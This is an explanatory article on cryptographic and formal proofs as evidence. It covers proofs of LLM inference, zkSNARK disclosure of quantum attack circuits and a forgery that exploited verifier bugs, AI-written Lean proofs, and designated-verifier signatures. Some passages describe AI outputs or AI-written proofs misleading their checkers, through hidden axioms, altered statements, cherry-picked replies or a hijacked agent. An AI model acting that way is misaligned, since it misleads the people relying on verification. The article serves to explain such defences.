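Suppose the provider had secretly run a cheaper model with a 7 in place of the 4. The second output would be 41, and the line through the outputs would equal 61 at the challenge instead of 8. Unless the provider got lucky with a later challenge, it would eventually have to state a wrong value for the weights or the inputs. A real matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has nearly 17 million weights, but the sumcheck over its columns takes only twelve rounds.

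Rounding and similar steps are not sums of products, so they need another method. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) combines sumcheck with *lookup arguments*. In a lookup argument, a table lists every permitted input with its output, and the prover shows that each pair it used is in the table.

杨 (2026) reports in *Anthropic 开源 FlashProve 系统* that a single FlashProve inference takes about 2,000 sumchecks. A live verifier could not conveniently send challenges for all of them. Razzaq (2026) explains in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* that the system starts from an *interactive oracle proof*, in which the verifier reads only a few positions of the prover's long messages, and uses hash functions to turn it into a finished proof. Ben-Sasson, Chiesa and Spooner published the standard method for this in 2016, and Chiesa also worked on FlashProve. The prover commits to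 each message with a hash tree and then applies the Fiat–Shamir transform, so a hash determines both the challenges and the positions to open.

杨 specifies BLAKE2, a standard hash function, which suits a proof that readers check directly. Relying on hashes also avoids depending on the discrete logarithm problem, which a large quantum computer could solve.

To check the claim, the reader needs the commitment, the input, the output and the proof. The release includes a fast verifier in C++ and a slower one in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics. The two verifiers agreed on every test proof, but Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code match exactly.

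### What the speed figures count

The prover handles about 110 tokens a second on one H100 with 24 processor cores and about 290 GB of RAM. A proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is 18.78 MB. Checking it takes 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, or 21 seconds on one, and doesn't require a GPU.

The 110 tokens include the prompt. The team proved 24 requests of 1,024 tokens each together in about 223 seconds, or 110 tokens a second. In this main test, each proof checked only the first output token after the prompt, so the H100 confirmed one output token about every nine seconds. 孙 reports that checking every token of the reply took no measurable extra time, which makes sense because the single pass calculates the scores at every position anyway. The speed in that test was 39.1 reply tokens a second, which implies about 360 reply tokens per request.

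Batching makes a large difference because the requests in a batch share the data needed to check the weight commitment. One request on its own takes 58 seconds, or about 18 tokens a second.

Proving takes about 72 times as much chip time as running the same requests on vLLM, a common program for serving models, and about 94 times as much at the highest load tested. The comparison covers only the *prefill*, in which a model reads text in one pass. Writing a reply token by token takes more chip time per token, so the multiple is probably lower when compared with all the chip time needed to serve a long reply.

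Even so, few providers could afford to prove every reply. Proving one request in a thousand would add only 7 to 9% to the prefill computation, but a provider that chooses which request to prove will pick one it answered honestly. FlashProve lets the customer ask for a proof after receiving the reply, when the provider can no longer change it. Because the proof comes later, 孙 notes, a user may act on a malicious reply before finding out that it was false, and nobody can take back information the reply has leaked.

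### Limits on length, arithmetic and token choice

FlashProve currently handles at most 1,024 tokens, counting both the prompt and the reply. That is roughly 750 English words, enough for a short question but not for a contract or a long programming task.

The proof also covers a particular version of the model. The researchers took public weights with four bits each and converted the model to whole numbers, which avoids the small rounding differences of ordinary AI chips. A provider that serves a different version may have trouble proving honest replies. If two candidate tokens have scores of 10.01 and 10.02, a rounding difference can reverse their order, and no valid proof then exists for the token the customer received. To avoid this, the provider would have to serve the whole-number version, whose answers may be slightly worse.

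In the main test, the proof shows that the model gave the output token the highest score. Many services instead choose at random among the likely tokens. The statement being proved would then have to include the random numbers. If the provider alone picked these numbers, it could keep trying new sets until one led to an answer it liked, and every attempt would have a valid proof. This is another form of grinding, used to manipulate the answer rather than the proof. The customer could prevent it by supplying some of the randomness after the provider has committed to its own.

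### One answer for thirty institutions

Suppose thirty institutions want to check the same answer. The provider makes one proof in 58 seconds, which costs about five cents in chip time if an H100 rents for $3 an hour. Each institution downloads a 6.5 MB commitment and an 18.78 MB proof, then checks the proof in 17 to 21 seconds on a single processor thread. Together, the thirty institutions download about 760 MB and use about ten minutes of processor time.

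Thirty live sessions, each requiring as much work as generating a proof, would take the H100 29 minutes. With the public proof, the provider only has to let a thirty-first institution download it.

The 39-minute setup adds less than a thousandth of a second per request when spread over 16 million requests. But an institution that wants to check many answers has to download a proof for each one, and the total download soon becomes large.

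### What a valid proof establishes

A valid FlashProve proof supports the claim that the committed weights, run by specified rules on a specified input, give a specified output. The input is everything the model received, including the hidden instructions that many companies place before a user's question. A customer who doesn't know those instructions can't check the proof unless the designers extend the system to hide part of the input.

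The proof doesn't show which product the weights belong to. For an open model such as Maverick, the provider can reveal how it made the commitment, and anyone with the right hardware can repeat the calculation. For a secret model, an institution needs someone it trusts to confirm that a commitment belongs to a particular model, such as the one a regulator approved. A provider that replaces a commitment after 16 million requests has to show that the new one contains the same weights.

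The proof also doesn't show that a conversation took place. The provider can invent a question, run the model on it and prove the answer, or ask the same question in fifty wordings and publish only the most flattering reply. A reader who sees only the file can't rule this out, though a customer who holds the original question and reply can. The answer can also be false or dangerous even when the proof is valid.

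Constantin (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that regulators could use such proofs to check that a provider's chips serve approved models. But a proof doesn't account for a company's other computation. 孙 points out that a company can prove its declared inference while training another model. To rule that out, an inspector would also need to know how many chips the company has and what each one did.

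孙 also describes a more unusual use, in which a company could prove, before releasing a piece of software, that a model had spent at least a million tokens looking for a flaw without finding one. At 39.1 reply tokens a second, proving this would take one H100 about seven hours. The result would be weak evidence of safety, because the model could see no more than 1,024 tokens at a time and the company could have written prompts that were unlikely to uncover a flaw.

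### Other proofs of inference

Proofs of inference used to be far slower. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, a 2025 preprint reported that proving took 150 seconds per token for Llama-3 8B, a model with 8 billion weights, on one processor core. *AViD Workshop 2026* describes how several groups have, over the past two years, narrowed the gap between running a model and proving its output.

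Like FlashProve, *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) is meant to guard against a provider that saves money by secretly running a smaller model. Gailly and colleagues describe zkGPT as a partial implementation that proves a single token. DeepProve covers every token the model generates. It certifies that the finished output is correct without repeating the generation, because a circuit that did so would grow with the square of the text's length.

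| System | Model | Proving speed | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | 110 tokens a second, or 39 reply tokens | 17 seconds |
| VerInf | Llama 4 Maverick | 1,000 tokens in 14.3 hours | 17.7 hours |
| DeepProve | Gemma 3 | 86 tokens a minute | 1 to 3.7 seconds |
| DeepProve | GPT-2 | 174 tokens a minute | 1 to 3.7 seconds |

DeepProve's models are much smaller than FlashProve's. The largest version of GPT-2 has 1.5 billion weights, and the largest version of Gemma 3 has 27 billion. Gailly and colleagues reached 1,855 tokens a minute by spreading the work over several machines, while FlashProve reached 39 reply tokens a second, or about 2,340 a minute, on one chip. The hardware differs, so an exact comparison is impossible. DeepProve's proofs are quicker to check.

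FlashProve processes tokens more than 5,000 times as fast as VerInf, an earlier open-source system, but part of that speedup comes from hardware, because VerInf's test ran on a DGX Spark, a small desktop machine. For thirty institutions, proof size and verification time matter more. VerInf's proof takes up 93.6 GB, so they would have to download 2.8 terabytes between them, and each would then need most of a day to check it. Few people would ever verify a proof that large and slow to check, even though it is public in principle.

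Attestable's system, announced in August 2026, accepts about 16,000 tokens, sixteen times FlashProve's limit. According to noze, the system also converts the matrix multiplications to whole numbers, and the company describes its results on one H100 as early.

### Proofs of benchmark scores

An institution often cares more about how well a model performs in general than about a single answer. Companies publish benchmark scores for their models, but outsiders who can't obtain the weights have to take the scores on trust. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) proposed proving the model's outputs over a whole data set and packaging the proofs as an attestation of the score.

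By FlashProve's figures, one H100 would take about 2.6 hours to prove the answers to a test of 1,000 short questions. Each institution would download nearly 19 GB and take almost six hours to check the proofs one after another on a single thread. Using 24 threads for each proof hardly helps, but checking 24 proofs at once could cut the time to about 15 minutes, if the institution's computer has enough memory.

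Score attestations are more useful when individual replies also come with proofs. If the attestation and the reply's proof refer to the same commitment, a customer knows that the model that answered is the one that got the score.

A proved score can still mislead. A company that trained its model on the test questions can truthfully prove that the model answers all of them correctly, but that score is weak evidence of how well the model would answer new ones. An evaluator can avoid this by keeping the questions secret until the company has committed to its weights, much as a verifier withholds a challenge until the prover has sent its first message.

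### When the evidence is the verifier's own data

Claims about how well a model will do on new cases need evidence from outside the computation. In 2021, Goldwasser, Rothblum, Shafer and Yehudayoff studied such claims in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*. Their verifier has some labelled examples of its own, drawn at random from the cases of interest. An untrusted prover offers a rule for predicting the labels, and the verifier checks whether it is close to the best of its kind.

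Suppose a supplier offers a bank a rule that flags every payment above €500 as fraud. Of all payments, 3% are frauds below the limit, which the rule misses, and another 3% are harmless payments above it, which the rule flags, so the rule is wrong 6% of the time. The bank can estimate this error rate from its own records, but it also wants to know whether a different limit would do much better.

The supplier can answer with those two percentages. Any higher limit would still miss the frauds below €500, and any lower one would still flag the harmless payments above it. Every limit is therefore wrong at least 3% of the time, so the supplier's rule makes at most twice as many mistakes as the best limit would. The bank can confirm this by checking the two percentages, without searching for the best limit itself.

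The reduction in examples grows if the rule has a separate limit for each of d merchants. Learning all the limits takes a number of examples proportional to d. Goldwasser and her co-authors showed that checking a supplier's claim takes only about √d examples, because the bank can test all the stated percentages together instead of estimating each one. With 10,000 merchants, checking takes roughly a hundredth as many examples as learning, ignoring constant factors.

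They also found a family of rules for which checking takes almost as many examples as learning. Mutreja and Shafer (2023) later proved in *PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms* that no method can check rules of this complexity with far fewer than √d examples, and extended the approach to other statistical calculations.

A second bank that reads the record has to trust that the first bank's random numbers were fair and that the payments were a fair sample. If a rule is wrong 30% of the time, a dishonest verifier needs only about 1,430 payments to collect 1,000 that the rule got right and publish them as its sample. The rival reporter in the cave story did the same kind of editing. Even an honest record may not help the second bank, because its customers may make different kinds of payments.

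A hash can replace coin tosses, but it can't produce genuine payments with correct labels. It can select rows from a file the bank has committed to, which stops the supplier from choosing them, but it doesn't prove where the file came from. Publishing the file also lets the next supplier fit a rule to exactly those payments.

In the payment-limits example, the supplier sends only one message, with the rule and the percentages. It can publish that message once for every bank to test against its own payments. Each bank then has its own grounds for belief, as Jackson suggested for readers of randomized primality proofs, but a reader without payment data remains unconvinced.

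*Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms*, from July 2026, is about certificates that let anyone check statistical results. One simple way for readers without data to check a rule is to have an agency they all trust collect the examples. The supplier commits to its rule, the agency then publishes a fresh, signed sample, and the supplier proves how the committed rule performs on it. Readers must trust the agency's sampling and its timing, and the agency needs new examples for each later supplier.

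## Accepting a proof that another institution passes on

If a regulator runs the verifier on a publicly checkable proof from a foreign colleague and it accepts, the regulator has good evidence that a particular program, run on some hidden input, produced the stated public outputs. The announcement that came with the proof probably contains broader claims. In spring 2026, Google published a proof of this kind, and a security firm forged one that appeared to show a better result.

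### Google's secret circuits

A quantum computer works on quantum bits, or *qubits*, and a *quantum circuit* is the list of operations it carries out on them. A large enough quantum computer could use Shor's algorithm to calculate private keys in elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects Bitcoin, Ethereum and much internet traffic. In March, *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* (Babbush and Neven, 2026) announced that Google had found circuits that do this with far fewer resources. One needs fewer than 1,200 error-corrected qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, and the other fewer than 1,450 qubits and 70 million gates. A *Toffoli gate* flips one bit if two others are both 1. These gates take so many resources on a quantum computer that their number largely determines the running time. Google estimated that a machine with under half a million physical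 qubits, about a twentieth of the number in earlier estimates, could break a key in minutes.

Google kept the circuits secret and published a zkSNARK for each. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* gives the formal statements. For the version with fewer qubits, Google proved that it has a circuit with a given SHA-256 hash that correctly adds points on Bitcoin's elliptic curve for 9,024 test inputs and uses at most 1,175 qubits, 2.7 million Toffoli gates and 17 million operations in total. Shor's algorithm repeats point addition, which accounts for most of its computation.

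Google could not pick test inputs on which a faulty circuit works, because the checking program derives the inputs from the circuit's code with SHAKE256. Changing a single gate changes all 9,024 of them. A circuit that is wrong on more than 1% of inputs would pass with probability at most 0.99^9024, or about 1/2^130. A live verifier who accepted an error of 1/2^40 would have needed only about 2,760 inputs, but a hashed test needs more because the prover can grind, that is, keep altering the circuit until it gets inputs that pass. A few wrong additions don't matter, because Shor's algorithm still works if a small share of the values are wrong.

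The announced figures come from a further calculation. Each addition also needs 16 more qubits and 196,608 more Toffoli gates to look up numbers in a table, and the whole algorithm takes 28 additions. That makes 1,191 qubits and

28 · (2,700,000 + 196,608) ≈ 81 million

The counts, including Toffoli gates, are within the announced 1,200 and 90 million. Symbolic Software's *Recommending Post-Quantum Native Design Under Epistemic Duress* points out that the proof covers only the point addition, not the rest of the algorithm or how errors build up over 28 additions. These steps use well-known methods, so they are probably right. The half million physical qubits and the running time are much less certain, since they depend on low error rates demonstrated on small machines holding on a far larger one.

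### A forgery that the verifier accepted

Two weeks later, Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* presented a proof for a circuit with 1,164 qubits, 8.3 million operations and no Toffoli gates. The proof had the same *verification key* (the short value that identifies the program whose execution is proved) as Google's proofs, and Google's original verifier accepted it.

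Keegan Ryan made the forgery by exploiting bugs in Google's checking program, without finding a better quantum circuit or breaking any cryptography. His proof correctly showed that the program had run and accepted his circuit. The program's developers had switched off some of the programming language's safety checks, presumably because the proof takes more computation with each extra check. The program also didn't confirm that the circuit file was well formed, and a malformed file could make it carry out Toffoli gates without counting them.

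Another bug allowed operations that can't be undone, although every gate in a quantum circuit must be reversible. Ryan could therefore use ordinary computer logic, which takes less memory. His circuit had nearly six million Toffoli gates, and no quantum computer could run it.

An expert would have been suspicious of a circuit without Toffoli gates, but Ryan could have claimed a believable number just as easily. The proof itself looks no different from a proof of a real improvement. Once the bugs were known, a reader could rely on Google's original proofs only by trusting Google not to have exploited the bugs.

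Google repaired the program and published new proofs for the same circuits in mid-April, and its scientific claims stood. The revised paper notes that the revision fixes a software bug that had allowed an exploit against the proof's soundness. The new proofs have a new verification key, but the forgery still passes under the old one, so a recipient has to know which key is current. The published hashes of the circuits also changed, because Google now hashes the circuit files instead of the program's internal copy. Anyone who had saved the March hashes would find that they no longer matched and would have to look up why.

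Ryan says he could find the bugs only because Google had released its checking program with good documentation. If Google had kept the program secret as well, the bugs might still be there.

### Two months of secrecy

Google's team had previously published its attack circuits in full. This time it withheld them, arguing that the details had become too useful to attackers. It said defenders mainly needed to know what resources an attack requires, since people who overestimate them may put off switching to safer cryptography. Security researchers often keep a flaw secret until there is a fix, and replacing elliptic-curve cryptography is unusually slow. The team also wanted to back up its figures, because a cryptocurrency's value depends on public confidence and even an unsupported warning could damage it.

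The secret lasted about two months. On 1 June, Gidney (2026), who had found Google's improvement himself, congratulated a French researcher in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* on being the first to match the circuits. He explains that he and his colleagues had already described the main technique in a paper on another quantum algorithm, so anyone could work out the improvement from their earlier work.

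The French researcher's circuits are in Schrottenloher (2026), *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms*. They use about 1.5% more qubits than Google's and 6.5% to 10% fewer Toffoli gates. The code is public. In September, *Efficient Record-and-Replay Arithmetic for Quantum Elliptic-Curve Point Addition* (2026) reported a circuit with 1,419 qubits and 1.36 million Toffoli gates per addition, including the table lookups. Google's limits for its low-gate version, counted the same way, are 1,441 qubits and 2.3 million Toffoli gates, although the two teams tested correctness differently. *ECDSA.Fail* (2026) describes an open project in which people and AI agents improve such circuits and a program checks each attempt.

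Gidney had liked the idea of disclosure by proof, but now concludes that "we should just publish openly." He argues that announcing a secret solution attracts many more people to the problem, and that knowing a solution exists makes it easier to find. He adds that if quantum computers able to break keys already existed, the announcement would show criminals whom to threaten for the method.

Gidney's argument seems stronger than Google's in this case. Switching to new cryptography takes years, so two months of secrecy gave defenders very little protection. Secrecy would be more useful for a flaw that people can fix in a few weeks, if earlier papers don't reveal the method. Even then, Trail of Bits argues that a proof doesn't replace eventually publishing the details, because defenders need them and other researchers can build on them.

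Schrottenloher's open circuits are also better evidence for an institution that wants to rely on the resource estimate, because it can read and test them without trusting Google's checking program. Symbolic Software objects that when a result is disclosed by proof, readers can no longer audit it and can only check a claim that the prover chose. It considers Google highly credible, but warns that less credible organizations would use the same method if it became normal. It still advised its clients to design new systems with quantum-resistant cryptography, because permanently exposing keys and data by acting too late is worse than doing some engineering work too early.

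### What to check besides the verifier's verdict

A recipient should first write down the claim it wants to rely on and compare it with the formal statement. In Google's case, "adds points correctly on 9,024 inputs" is a much weaker claim than "breaks a Bitcoin key in nine minutes." The recipient may also need to read the source code. Google's formal statement derives the inputs from the circuit's hash, while the description of the program derives them from the circuit's bytes. Either method would work, but only the source code shows which one the proof covers.

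The prover also shouldn't choose the rule it has to satisfy. *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (Gopalakrishna, 2026) describes a system in which one AI agent proves to another that, for example, a client's order is below a limit, without revealing the amount. A separate team sets and signs the limits, because otherwise an agent under an attacker's control could set a limit of two billion and truthfully prove that the order was below it.

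The recipient needs to know where the verification key and any commitments came from. A sender that supplies the key could write a program that approves everything and send the key for that program. The safest course is to compile the published source code and check that it produces the same key. A commitment to a model's weights needs similar care.

The recipient should also get the verifier from someone other than the sender, or compile it from code that an independent expert has read. Reading the source code is not always enough, though. One of Google's bugs triggered behaviour that the programming language leaves undefined, so Ryan had to study the compiled program to find out what would happen.

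Some proofs depend on a trusted setup, and the recipient should find out who took part in it and when. Google's proofs depend on one because the last step in producing them uses a zkSNARK called Groth16. That step also relies on elliptic curves, so a quantum computer of the kind Google describes could forge the proofs, as Google's team acknowledges. The proofs are good evidence while no such machine exists, but a copy that first appears afterwards would prove nothing. Institutions that need long-term evidence should have a copy timestamped now.

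A valid proof may also be old or someone else's. This hardly matters for a mathematical fact, but a bank could reuse last year's proof that it had enough money. In Gopalakrishna's system, the recipient's side issues a fresh random number for each request. The proof's hash covers this number, the identities of both agents and the order, so the proof is valid only for that request. Google's formal statement, by contrast, doesn't include Google's name, so anyone could copy the file and claim to own the circuits, and the verifier would still accept the proof.

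Finally, the recipient has to ask whether the input data were genuine. If a client's order is for €900 and the limit is €500, a dishonest prover can commit to €400 and prove that €400 is below the limit. Gopalakrishna considers this a more serious obstacle than the amount of computation that proving takes. He suggests linking the proof to an *attestation*, in which a protected part of a chip signs a report of which program read the value. The recipient then has to trust the chip's maker, and the database could still be wrong. He has tested the idea only with a simulated attestation service. Google's proof avoids the problem because its claim is about the circuit itself, so the input doesn't have to match any outside record.

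### Mathematics written by AI and checked in Lean

AI models now write long mathematical proofs in Lean, the language used to write one of FlashProve's verifiers. A Lean file contains a statement and its complete proof, and a program called the *kernel* checks every step against the rules of logic.

Checking a Lean proof involves no challenge, so it doesn't matter who wrote the file or when, as with the factors of 91. Grinding doesn't weaken the evidence either, even if an AI makes a billion failed attempts in private, because a false statement has no valid proof to find as long as the logic is consistent and the kernel works. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) compare Lean proofs to the certificates that cryptographic protocols produce. Unlike a zkSNARK, a Lean file reveals the whole proof and can be enormous.

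Fermat's Last Theorem is an example. According to Anthropic, Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof was 129 pages long and took months to verify. In 2026, a team of Claude models produced a Lean version of about 13 million lines. Nobody could read it all, but a recipient only has to understand the theorem's statement and use Lean's kernel to check the rest.

The mathematician Terence Tao warns that an AI-written Lean file can still be worthless if no Lean expert supervised it. The file may add its own *axioms*, assumptions the kernel accepts without proof. The formal statement may also differ from the intended one in a way that makes it easy to prove. For example, someone could prove almost anything about "every even prime number greater than 2", because there are none. Tao considers the risk particularly high when AI wrote both the statement and the proof.

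*Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, describes increasingly strict checks. A simple command lists every axiom a proof uses. Three axioms are standard, and an unfinished proof adds an extra one to the list. The strictest check is for proofs whose author may be trying to deceive the reader, and the guide puts all unreviewed AI proofs in this category.

For that check, the recipient writes the theorem's statement and gives it to a tool called comparator along with the received proof. Lean files can run other code while Lean processes them, so comparator has Lean process them in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment meant to protect the rest of the computer. Comparator then runs the kernel outside the sandbox and checks that the proved theorem matches the recipient's statement.

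The recipient still has to trust Lean's logic, the kernel, comparator and the sandbox. According to its documentation, comparator can use a second kernel, so that only one of the two has to be correct. In a talk in June, the Lean project said that disagreements between independent kernels reveal bugs that neither would catch alone.

Mathematical proofs of this kind need no trusted setup, fresh random number or genuine customer data. The main remaining danger is that the recipient has written or accepted the wrong statement, which no kernel can detect.

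### Where formal checking stops

Researchers also use Lean to check proof systems. Google made its proofs with SP1, which comes from the company Succinct. Succinct had thirty pages of new arguments that nobody had peer-reviewed, and Dalal reports in *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* that Claude formalized the main theorems. Dalal considers this strong evidence that the theorems follow from their assumptions, but not a substitute for thorough peer review. Such theorems describe a protocol on paper, and the program that people run may behave differently.

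This gap can be large, as it was for SP1, which simulates a simple computer and proves that a program ran correctly on it. In October 2025, Succinct and the firm Nethermind announced that they had verified 62 of the computer's instructions in Lean. In *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube*, Gunton (2026) found complete and correct proofs for only 51.

| Type of instruction | Announced as verified | Complete and correct proofs |
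|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic and logic | 41 | 40 |
| Jumps, branches and related instructions | 10 | 7 |
| Reading and writing memory | 11 | 4 |

Because of a copying error, one arithmetic theorem assumed that the same number was both 0 and 1. Lean accepts any conclusion from a contradiction, so the theorem would not have exposed a fault in the instruction, although the instruction was implemented correctly. Several theorems about reading two or four bytes from memory compared SP1 with the rule for reading one byte. Others relied on unfinished proofs, and some instructions had no theorem.

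An ordinary test suite found that a bug in one of the jump instructions made the prover crash on some valid programs. The bug didn't allow forgeries, and Succinct fixed it. The Lean theorem didn't cover the bug because it assumed that the problematic case would not occur. An AI-assisted review found the meaningless theorem and the wrong comparisons.

Even a perfect verification of SP1 would not have stopped Trail of Bits' forgery, because SP1 correctly proved what Google's program did and the program was wrong. A recipient therefore has to assess both the proof system and the program whose execution it proves.

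Pogorelec explains that FlashProve's Lean verifier is proved, in Lean, to accept only statements covered by the soundness theorem. The faster C++ verifier has no such guarantee. The two agreed on the test proofs, but the C++ verifier could still accept a carefully constructed forgery that the Lean verifier rejects. Before making a decision with serious consequences, a recipient could also run the slower Lean verifier.

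The paper, the Lean protocol and the running code may still differ, as Anthropic warns. Somebody has to read the Lean statements and decide whether they express the intended claim, and the release includes an interactive viewer to help. None of the prover has been formally checked. A bug in the prover can't make a correct verifier accept a false claim, but it could cause honest proofs to fail or leak information about the weights.

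*FlashProve-Next* gives recipients an unusually specific list of what nobody has checked by machine, which an auditor can use as a starting point. The list includes the link between the code that builds the proof's equations and the formal model of them, part of the security argument for the commitments, and a complete zero-knowledge proof for the current version. The rules for rounding errors have been tested on millions of blocks and rows of data but not formally proved.

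In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) wants people to stop calling software "formally verified" and to say which properties of which system they have proved. He argues that AI has made such proofs far more common, so readers can no longer assume that a careful researcher chose a meaningful property. A recipient should also ask which version of the software the proof describes. Gunton, for example, found no record of the SP1 version that the Lean proofs were about.

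## Keeping a proof from being passed on

Sometimes a prover wants to convince one party and nobody else. A company may have to show an auditor that it can pay its debts, without giving the auditor a certificate that a rival could buy and rely on. An ordinary digital signature is unsuitable because anyone can copy and check it. In *Undeniable Signatures*, Chaum and van Antwerpen (1990) warned that certified copies of sensitive commitments could help blackmailers and industrial spies. Chaum later wrote that a signature anyone can check is "too much authentication" for many uses.

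The methods below keep outsiders from knowing whether a claim is genuine, but they don't hide the claim itself. The auditor can still repeat the company's figures to a rival, who then has to decide whether to believe the auditor.

### Signatures that need the signer's help

Chaum and van Antwerpen solved this with a signature that nobody can check without the signer's help. With the earlier numbers (modulus 23, g = 2, secret x = 7, public key y = 13), the signature on a message m is z = m^x mod 23. For the message 8, it is 8^7 mod 23 = 12. To check the signature, an outsider who sees the 8 and the 12 would have to determine whether the same exponent takes 2 to 13 and 8 to 12. Nobody knows a practical way to do this with large numbers.

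The signer can confirm the signature to a verifier like this:

1. The verifier secretly picks two random numbers, a = 2 and b = 3, and sends the challenge z^a·y^b = 12^2 · 13^3 = 3.
2. The signer reverses the exponent 7 by raising the challenge to the power 8, since 7 · 8 = 56 is 1 modulo 11. The answer is 3^8 = 6.
3. The verifier calculates m^a·g^b = 8^2 · 2^3, which is also 6, and accepts.

Eleven pairs (a, b) lead to the challenge 3. If the signature were false, each pair would require a different answer, so the signer would have to guess and would have a 1/11 chance of passing.

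A signer might also give a wrong answer on purpose, to disown a real signature. The verifier therefore sends a second challenge, using new numbers c and d. Suppose somebody presents 9 as the signature on 8. An honest signer answers 18 to the first challenge and, if c = 4 and d = 1, 13 to the second. The verifier divides these answers by g^b and g^d respectively, which leaves 8 and 18, then raises 8 to the power c and 18 to the power a. Both results are 2, and this match shows that the signature is false. A signer falsely denying a real signature would have only a 1/11 chance of producing a match, which is why Chaum and van Antwerpen called the signatures *undeniable*.

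Gennaro, Krawczyk and Rabin write in *RSA-Based Undeniable Signatures* that a judge in a dispute can require the signer to confirm or deny the signature, and that a signer who refuses remains bound by it. Their version uses RSA, a common signature scheme. The signer can give an agent a number that lets the agent confirm signatures but not make them. Publishing that number turns all the signatures into ordinary ones.

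*ECDSA-compatible Delegable Undeniable Signature* (Ng and Tauber, 2019) applies delegation to personal credentials. A trusted party checks and signs a customer's age, and the customer can then prove to an online shop selling alcohol that the signature is valid.

### Verifiers who choose a challenge together

The signer decides when to confirm a signature but can't be sure who is watching. A verifier can relay an outsider's challenge to the signer, and the signer's answer can convince several outsiders if they agreed on that challenge.

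In an attack from 1991, the outsiders choose a challenge by tossing coins together. Chaum (1991), in *Some Weaknesses of "Weaknesses of Undeniable Signatures"*, replied that the outsiders could not trust one another. Anyone who knows a and b can calculate the expected answer m^a·g^b without the signer, even for a false signature, and so deceive the others.

Three years later, Jakobsson, in *Blackmailing using Undeniable Signatures*, found a way around this. Suppose a blackmailer has the signature 12 on the secret message 8 and wants to be able to convince the signer's enemy:

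1. The enemy picks the numbers 1 and 1, calculates 12 · 13 = 18, and commits to the 18. The blackmailer picks 1 and 2, calculates 12 · 13^2 = 4, and commits to the 4.
2. They open these commitments but keep the numbers they picked secret. The product, 18 · 4 = 3, is the challenge, and the signer answers 6.
3. The blackmailer commits to the answer and the message. Only then does the enemy reveal its two numbers.
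4. If the signer doesn't pay, the blackmailer reveals everything. The totals are a = 2 and b = 3, and the enemy finds that 8^2 · 2^3 is indeed 6.

The enemy is convinced because the blackmailer had to commit to an answer before knowing a and b. The same method works with any number of enemies. The signer may even think she is confirming a harmless message, because the challenge looks random no matter which signature it is for.

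In Chaum's later zero-knowledge version, the signer commits to her answer and opens the commitment only after the verifier reveals a and b, which let her see which signature she is confirming. But enemies can still take part by waiting for her commitment before they reveal their numbers.

### "The statement is true, or I know your key"

Jakobsson, Sako and Impagliazzo (1996), in *Designated Verifier Proofs and Their Applications*, made a proof convince only a chosen verifier by changing what the prover proves. To convince its auditor, for example, a company proves that either the statement is true or the company knows the auditor's secret key. The auditor knows that nobody else has its key, so it concludes that the statement is true. A rival who obtains the proof can't conclude this, because the auditor has the key and could have written the proof itself.

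One of their examples is an election in which a voter wants proof that the system counted her vote as she cast it. A coercer may demand to see the proof, but it won't convince him, because she could have made a similar proof for any vote.

The method uses a *trapdoor commitment*, which one party can open to any value. Suppose the auditor's secret key is 4 and its public key is 2^4 = 16. To commit to a number w, the company picks a random r and calculates 2^w · 16^r. For w = 6 and r = 1, the commitment is 12. The auditor can also open this 12 as w = 2 with r = 2, because 6 + 4·1 and 2 + 4·2 are both 10. The company can't do this because it doesn't know the secret key.

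If the signer in the zero-knowledge version of undeniable signatures uses such a commitment, Jakobsson's attack no longer works. The enemies know that the blackmailer, as the named verifier, could have opened the commitment to whatever answer was needed.

Jakobsson and colleagues also combined the idea with the Fiat–Shamir transform, so that the company can send a single message. Applied to Schnorr's protocol, where the statement is "I know the secret behind the key 13", it works like this:

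1. The company calculates the commitment 12, with w = 6 and r = 1, and Schnorr's first message, 9.
2. It hashes the statement, the auditor's key, the 12 and the 9. Suppose the hash is 8. The challenge is the hash plus w, or 14, which is 3 modulo 11.
3. It works out the answer 4, as in the first Schnorr session, and sends w, r, the first message and the answer.
4. The auditor recalculates the commitment, the hash and the challenge, and checks that 2^4 = 9 · 13^3.

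The company can't choose the challenge, because it had to commit to w before it knew the hash, but the auditor can. It picks the challenge 8 and the answer 3, and computes the first message 4 from them. If the hash of this first message, the commitment 12 and the other values is 5, the auditor needs w = 3 to get the challenge 8, so it opens the commitment to w = 3 with r = 10. The forged proof passes every check, although the auditor doesn't know the company's secret.

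The first scheme of this kind, designed for undeniable signatures, was flawed because its hash covered the commitment and the first messages but not the signature. Wang (2003), in *An Attack on Not-interactive Designated Verifier Proofs for Undeniable Signatures*, showed that a dishonest signer could convince the named verifier that an invalid signature was valid. As in the voting systems described earlier, a forger can choose the omitted value after computing the hash.

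A company can also address one proof to thirty institutions by multiplying their public keys and using the product as the key. All thirty would have to cooperate to forge a proof, so each institution is convinced as long as it has kept its own key secret. But an outsider who trusts even one of the thirty not to help with a forgery will also be convinced. If the group includes rival governments, it is hard to believe they all conspired. Addressing a separate proof to each institution protects the company better.

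### When the verifier's key is not its own

The proof convinces the auditor only if nobody else has the auditor's key. If a thief steals the key and gives it to the company, the company can convince the auditor of false statements. The proof fails to convince the rival only if the auditor could have used the key to make the proof itself.

The auditor and a rival can also plan ahead by creating the key together, with the auditor holding 1 and the rival holding 3. The public key is 2^1 · 2^3 = 16, as before, but neither of them knows the secret key, 4. The rival then knows that the auditor couldn't have forged the proof alone, so the proof convinces the rival too. Alternatively, the auditor can make a public key by hashing a sentence, then show the rival the sentence as evidence that nobody knows the secret key.

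The auditor can't convince the rival by handing over a copy of the key afterwards, because the auditor could still have written the proof. Jakobsson and colleagues exclude the case in which the rival controls everything the auditor calculates. A key locked inside a chip that runs only approved programs would probably cause the same problem, since the rival could check that the chip never forges proofs.

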